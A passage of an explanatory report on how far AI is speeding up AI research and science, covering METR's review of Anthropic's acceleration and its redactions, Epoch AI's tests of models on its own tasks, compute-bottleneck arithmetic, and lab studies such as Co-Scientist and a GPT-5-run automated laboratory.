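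From all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

This comparison covers one company before and after a date, with no control group, so the result could also reflect other changes. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest.

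By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled and the causes simply add up, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of its work to AI but does not yet have a system that could develop its own successor.

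### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

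The redacted evidence may support a doubling better than the benchmark scores do, but outsiders have to rely on METR's account of it. The evidence was inconclusive even with full access because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

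An earlier Anthropic report shows why the redactions matter. The public version, from August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

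### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. It also requires that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers one model, while the filing covers the direction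 of the company's research.

The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations because benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend may take precautions too late. That makes sense for a safety rule, but it means the announcement is not a new measurement of AI's effect. The filing does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

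Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Her conclusion relies on METR's central estimate. Using the figure for all developers, 1.4, would put the pace well short of a doubling.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

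Benchmark scores mostly come from tasks with clear answers, whereas researchers also have to decide what to study and which results matter. Epoch AI, the research group that created the Capabilities Index, tested AI models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would.

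Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores in October, at 65% each. Epoch graded the models' results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, using a list of requirements for each task.

In November, Epoch published results for six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work analysing a data centre.

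The models' main weaknesses were in judgement. They reused existing ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This makes the other weaknesses harder to fix by trial and error, which depends on recognising which attempt is better. AI systems that search for proofs can rely on an automatic check instead of their own judgement.

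These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch tested whether a model could do an employee's task to the employee's standard, but a draft that falls short can still save hours for the person who finishes it. Epoch's tasks also involve studying and explaining AI more than building it.

However, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart on Epoch's real work, despite having roughly the same score on the Capabilities Index. This is a reason for caution about METR's main measure, since a model whose score rises twice as fast may not be getting better at open-ended research twice as fast.

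### From hours saved to better models

Reported effects range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because AI improved quickly between studies and partly because the studies measured different things.

| What is measured | People and period | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Open-source programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer |
| Code merged per day | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much as in 2021–2024 |
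| Staff's own estimate of their speed | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 12 times as fast |
| Pace of model improvement | Anthropic, October 2026 | About twice as fast, roughly 80% of the increase due to AI |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if it were accurate, it would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast.

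Suppose a researcher spends four days writing the code for an experiment and one day studying the result. If AI cuts the coding to half a day, she can do more than three experiments in the time that one used to take. But if her team was already using all its computers, it will still run the same number of experiments per month. Then the team gains only if she uses the time she saved to choose better experiments or make each one use less computer time.

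Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be for progress to double. Models improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms, which achieve more with the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points to a yearly gain of 10. If the gain doubles to 20 points while computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the gain, they must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

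Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in a geometric average:

speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in researchers' work × speedup in computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the researchers' work must speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

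Her result is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but this is weak support for either figure. The polls were informal, and her answer depends heavily on the geometric average. Benjamin Jones's stronger bottlenecks, with θ = −1, would replace her formula with:

speedup in algorithms = 2 ÷ (1/speedup in researchers' work + 1/speedup in computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, even infinitely fast researchers could then only double the pace of algorithmic progress. That is less than the 2.5 to 3 times needed for AI models to improve twice as fast. So if METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause of the acceleration, a shortage of computing power probably limits AI research less than this formula implies, perhaps because AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment. Alternatively, the acceleration may be smaller than METR estimates, or AI may have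 contributed less to it.

Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates showed that past spending by AI companies does not settle how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. METR's data from inside Anthropic could be more informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed some material, including the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

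## Whether the gains from specialised AI carry over to general-purpose AI

AI companies do most of their experiments on computers, so a language model can write an experiment, run it and read the result. Biologists and chemists have to grow cells, mix liquids and wait for the results. General-purpose AI may still help them as much as specialised AI has, but that depends on why the specialised systems worked.

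### What the specialised successes had in common

The best specialised systems had plenty of training data of consistent quality. AlphaFold2 was trained on protein structures that laboratories had deposited in one archive over five decades, and GraphCast was trained on 39 years of consistent weather records. These systems also had well-defined outputs, such as the position of each atom or tomorrow's temperature. Users could tell how far to trust an output, either from a tested error rate or from a quick check.

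The last condition is that somebody was ready to use the result. Biologists could act on a predicted structure straight away, while most drug researchers had no reason to act on the same database. Bazzichi and colleagues cite similar evidence that AI speeds up discovery most in drug companies whose scientists know the field well enough to filter out false positives.

These conditions are drawn from successes, so they may not all be necessary. But GNoME shows what can happen when one is missing. It had data, a clear output and a fairly quick check, yet few chemists had a use for most of its 381,000 crystals.

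It takes human work to create the conditions in which specialised AI succeeds. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people choose a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success. General-purpose AI is most attractive where nobody has done this work, which is also where its answers are hardest to check.

### Which methods transfer

The table compares what a general model can do by itself with what it can do by operating specialised software.

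| Method | General model alone | With specialised software | What it lacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a result instead of measuring it | Usually poor | Good | Training on enough measurements, a tested error rate |
| Choosing what to test | Good on familiar problems | Good | A reliable way to learn from new results |
| Replacing a slow simulation | Impractical for large ones | Good | A practical way to produce millions of numbers |
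| Searching with an automatic check | Very good in mathematics | Very good | A quick check, in most other sciences |

On **prediction**, leading chat models barely beat a random walk when asked for protein coordinates. There are exceptions. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes a report by Anthropic that Claude can work out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum without specialised software.

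General models can also sound more expert than they are. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026) tested AI systems on research problems about batteries and other materials. Google's Gemini scored 0.75 for coherent reasoning but 0.04 for proposing a specific mechanism. A small model trained on chemistry scored lower for reasoning (0.55) but higher for the mechanism (0.17).

The evidence on **choosing tests** is mixed. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robotic system mixed dyes to match a target colour, and a language model needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. The task was simple, and the study consisted of six runs.

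Möller and colleagues describe a harder search, for a catalyst with 25 settings to vary, in which a language model did worse. The model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. With the same budget of 160 experiments, a team of experts tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from the model's two runs. But the experts spent 34.7 hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the model, which also got through experiments twice as fast. If experiments are cheap, the faster method might still find a better catalyst by running more of them.

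Another study they cite, by Gupta and colleagues, suggests why language models can struggle with unfamiliar problems. The researchers shuffled the experimental results before showing them to the model, so that a good recipe might appear to have failed. The model did about as well as it had with the unshuffled results, so it was evidently choosing recipes from what it learned in training and making little use of the new data.

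Bayesian optimisation learns from new data but has no built-in knowledge of chemistry, so it makes sense to combine it with a language model. In Möller and colleagues' system, a language model sets up the optimisation and handles anything that needs interpretation, while an ordinary program does the repetitive work. Over five days and 23 experiments, the system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59%. It used much less starting material than a campaign directed by people and cost less, even with the language model included.

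In another test, the system searched for a liquid whose droplets met a surface at about 65 degrees. It detected and corrected a measurement fault, reached 67.8 degrees, and concluded that the available ingredients probably could not get closer. An optimiser without a language model might have kept searching. Each test was a single campaign, so the results show that combining a language model with an optimiser can work, but not how often it does.

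Language models are poorly suited to **simulation** because it requires so much output. Each six-hour step of a GraphCast forecast consists of about 227 million numbers. At 1,000 numbers a second, a language model would take 63 hours to write out one step. It makes more sense for the language model to run GraphCast, or to help write the code for a similar system. Researchers would still need good training data and a fair comparison with standard methods.

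**Checked search** has carried over best to general-purpose AI, as the proofs of 2026 show. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biology is harder because biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, if a drug fails to kill cancer cells in a dish, the idea may be wrong, or the dose may have been too low.

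### Work that specialised AI left to people

General models can also read papers, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and carry results from one step to the next, none of which AlphaFold does. These abilities could matter more than greater accuracy at tasks machines already do, because the tasks still left to people limit the pace of research.

Jones calculates what a tenfold acceleration of research would require, using the same starting point as his earlier example. If AI automates 60% of the tasks people still do, machines must also become about 100 times as productive, compared with only about 10 times if it automates 80%.

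Machines that link the steps of research existed before language models. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that he and others built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments, and revised those hypotheses. Its knowledge of biology was written in formal logic, while a language model can draw on ordinary papers. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to Adam's successor, Eve. The new system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with little human help.

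In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions for studying how electrons behave in extremely thin materials. The agent planned the measurements, operated the instruments, analysed the data and wrote a report, working for up to six days at a time.

General-purpose models also have more mundane uses. Researchers at the University of Queensland turned an outdated machine into an electron microscope that can measure tiny structures unattended. *Converting a superseded Raith electron beam pattern generator* (2026) credits models from Anthropic and OpenAI with help on the code. Without that help, a laboratory with no programmer might never have attempted the conversion.

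A system that produces more hypotheses also creates more testing work. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation of an AI scientist called Kosmos, warns that fluent writing can look like careful reasoning. The evaluation compared Kosmos's reported discoveries with simple null models, which show how good a result could look by chance. It described such systems as promising but treated their output as preliminary hypotheses.

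### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is the best-known attempt to generate hypotheses with general-purpose AI. A scientist describes a research goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini search the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in a tournament. Other agents combine and refine the best ones, and the process repeats.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that tournament ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent longer on a problem. But AI also judged the tournament, so the ratings may partly measure what persuades AI.

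Human experts saw a smaller difference. They ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and the other three must have averaged about 2.55.

Laboratory tests provide better evidence. In the largest, Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its top 30 suggestions and picked five to test on cancer cells. Three inhibited the cells. One of these, binimetinib, worked at very low doses, although it had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease.

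The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. One type of leukaemia cell was 18 times as sensitive to it as the non-cancerous cells used for comparison. Two other types were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells, so a dose high enough to work against them might do more harm than good.

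Four successes out of eight is a good hit rate if few drugs would pass this test, but the study doesn't report how many would. Nobody tested a random selection of drugs, or the drugs that the same oncologists would have chosen without AI. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the work as support for the specific hypotheses tested, and notes that experts guided the work and chose which experiments to run.

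The system also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of the liver. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US as a cancer treatment.

Researchers had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria, but they had not yet published the answer. Given a little background, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. This is good evidence that it can propose a correct idea quickly. However, the researchers already knew that the question had an interesting answer and had confirmed it by experiment. A scientist with an open question would still have to test the top-ranked idea by experiment, and it might be wrong.

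### GPT-5 in charge of an automated laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which a language model also directed the experiments. They wanted to lower the cost of making protein in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months.

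Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost of a test protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. By their figures, each litre of the mixture cost about 23% less and produced 27% more protein. They took the earlier record from another team's published results, so differences between the laboratories could explain part of the gain.

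Besides loading the robots, staff made changes to the experiments. After early results varied too much, they changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. Before the fourth round, they introduced a new DNA design and a better way to prepare the cell extract. They also gave the model internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

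The staff's changes could account for much of the saving. Of the $276 saved per gram of protein, $242 came from needing less cell extract and DNA, the two ingredients that staff had improved. The remaining $34 came from the other ingredients.

The project shows that a general model can run a long series of useful experiments. But no chemist or Bayesian optimiser was given the same robots and number of tests, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 was better than the alternatives.

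### A randomised trial with beginners

Most laboratories have no such robots, so a language model can only advise the person at the bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such advice helps 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use leading language models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 sessions over eight weeks.

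Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

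Language models helped beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to them raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks and participants differed, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that a lack of practical skill was what limited beginners in the laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

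The trial is weaker evidence about professional research, because trained biologists already know how to handle cells and are more likely to use a language model to plan experiments or analyse data. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. A similar trial with working scientists could measure confirmed results per month.

### Whether science will still need human judgment

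Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to make scientists more productive without replacing their judgment, by which they mean the ability to recognise what matters, practically and ethically, and to guess at causes. They expect judgment to matter most where data is scarce, as when scientists choose a question or explain a surprising result.

They illustrate this with a search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech trained a model on 40 million quantum simulations and used it to screen a huge number of possible materials. Critics found problems with how well the suggested materials would bind carbon dioxide, and one wished "they had computed a bit less and thought a bit more." One of the scientists replied that they had aimed to try out better techniques, not to settle on new materials.

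Other evidence supports this. Experts beat the language model in the catalyst search, and leading models struggled to pick out the most important findings in Epoch AI's own research, Epoch found. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli that found specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to check and interpret its predictions. In their December review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

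The strongest evidence against this view comes from mathematics. In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that a mathematician must still supply the high-level intuition that guides AI to a proof. Later that year, general models found proofs of famous conjectures by themselves. But people had already identified those conjectures as important, so the proofs are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose good questions.

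AI has also improved quickly at puzzles that people solve by guessing a rule from two or three examples. Agrawal and colleagues report that leading models scored at most about 9% on one such test in early 2024 and that the best system reached 87.5% by the end of the year. On a harder version, AI had reached 54% by January 2026, close to the 60% scored by a typical person. Agrawal and colleagues still assume that a gap will remain across the full range of human judgment for roughly the next ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually close it.

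### Whether a century of biology could fit into a decade

Dario Amodei forecasts roughly tenfold faster progress in biology once there is "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in 2024 that such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, so it's too early to say that the forecast has failed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of ten years. Both men know the technology well, but Agrawal and colleagues note that optimism also helps AI companies raise money.

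Amodei accepts that something other than intelligence will limit progress once intelligence is abundant. He disagrees with more cautious researchers about how tight the remaining limits are. Jones expects them to stay tight where research depends on physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that the need to repeat cycles of experiments is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that automated laboratories can remove this bottleneck.

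The protein project partly supports OpenAI's argument. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken about five days if the laboratory could have run every test in a round at once and started the next round immediately. The project took six months. Much of the delay therefore came from equipment, preparation and organisation, and more robots and better planning could reduce it. The doubled pace of the catalyst experiments also suggests that the time people spend thinking can slow a laboratory down.

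Some biological delays are much harder to shorten. Rentosertib's phase III trial will treat each patient for a year, and faster analysis cannot shorten that treatment period. So far, drug trials have not become faster. The 2026 surge in particle physics preprints was in theoretical papers, not experimental ones, which also suggests that AI helps less with physical work.

AI could still produce more medicines from the same number of trials by choosing better drugs to test. Raising the approval rate for drugs that enter human trials from 7.9% to 40% would give about five times as many new drugs, but a tenfold increase would require 79% to succeed. For gains that large, AI would have to predict reliably what a drug will do in patients. Co-Scientist's successes in cells and lab-grown tissue can't show whether it can do this, because many drugs that work at that stage later fail in people.
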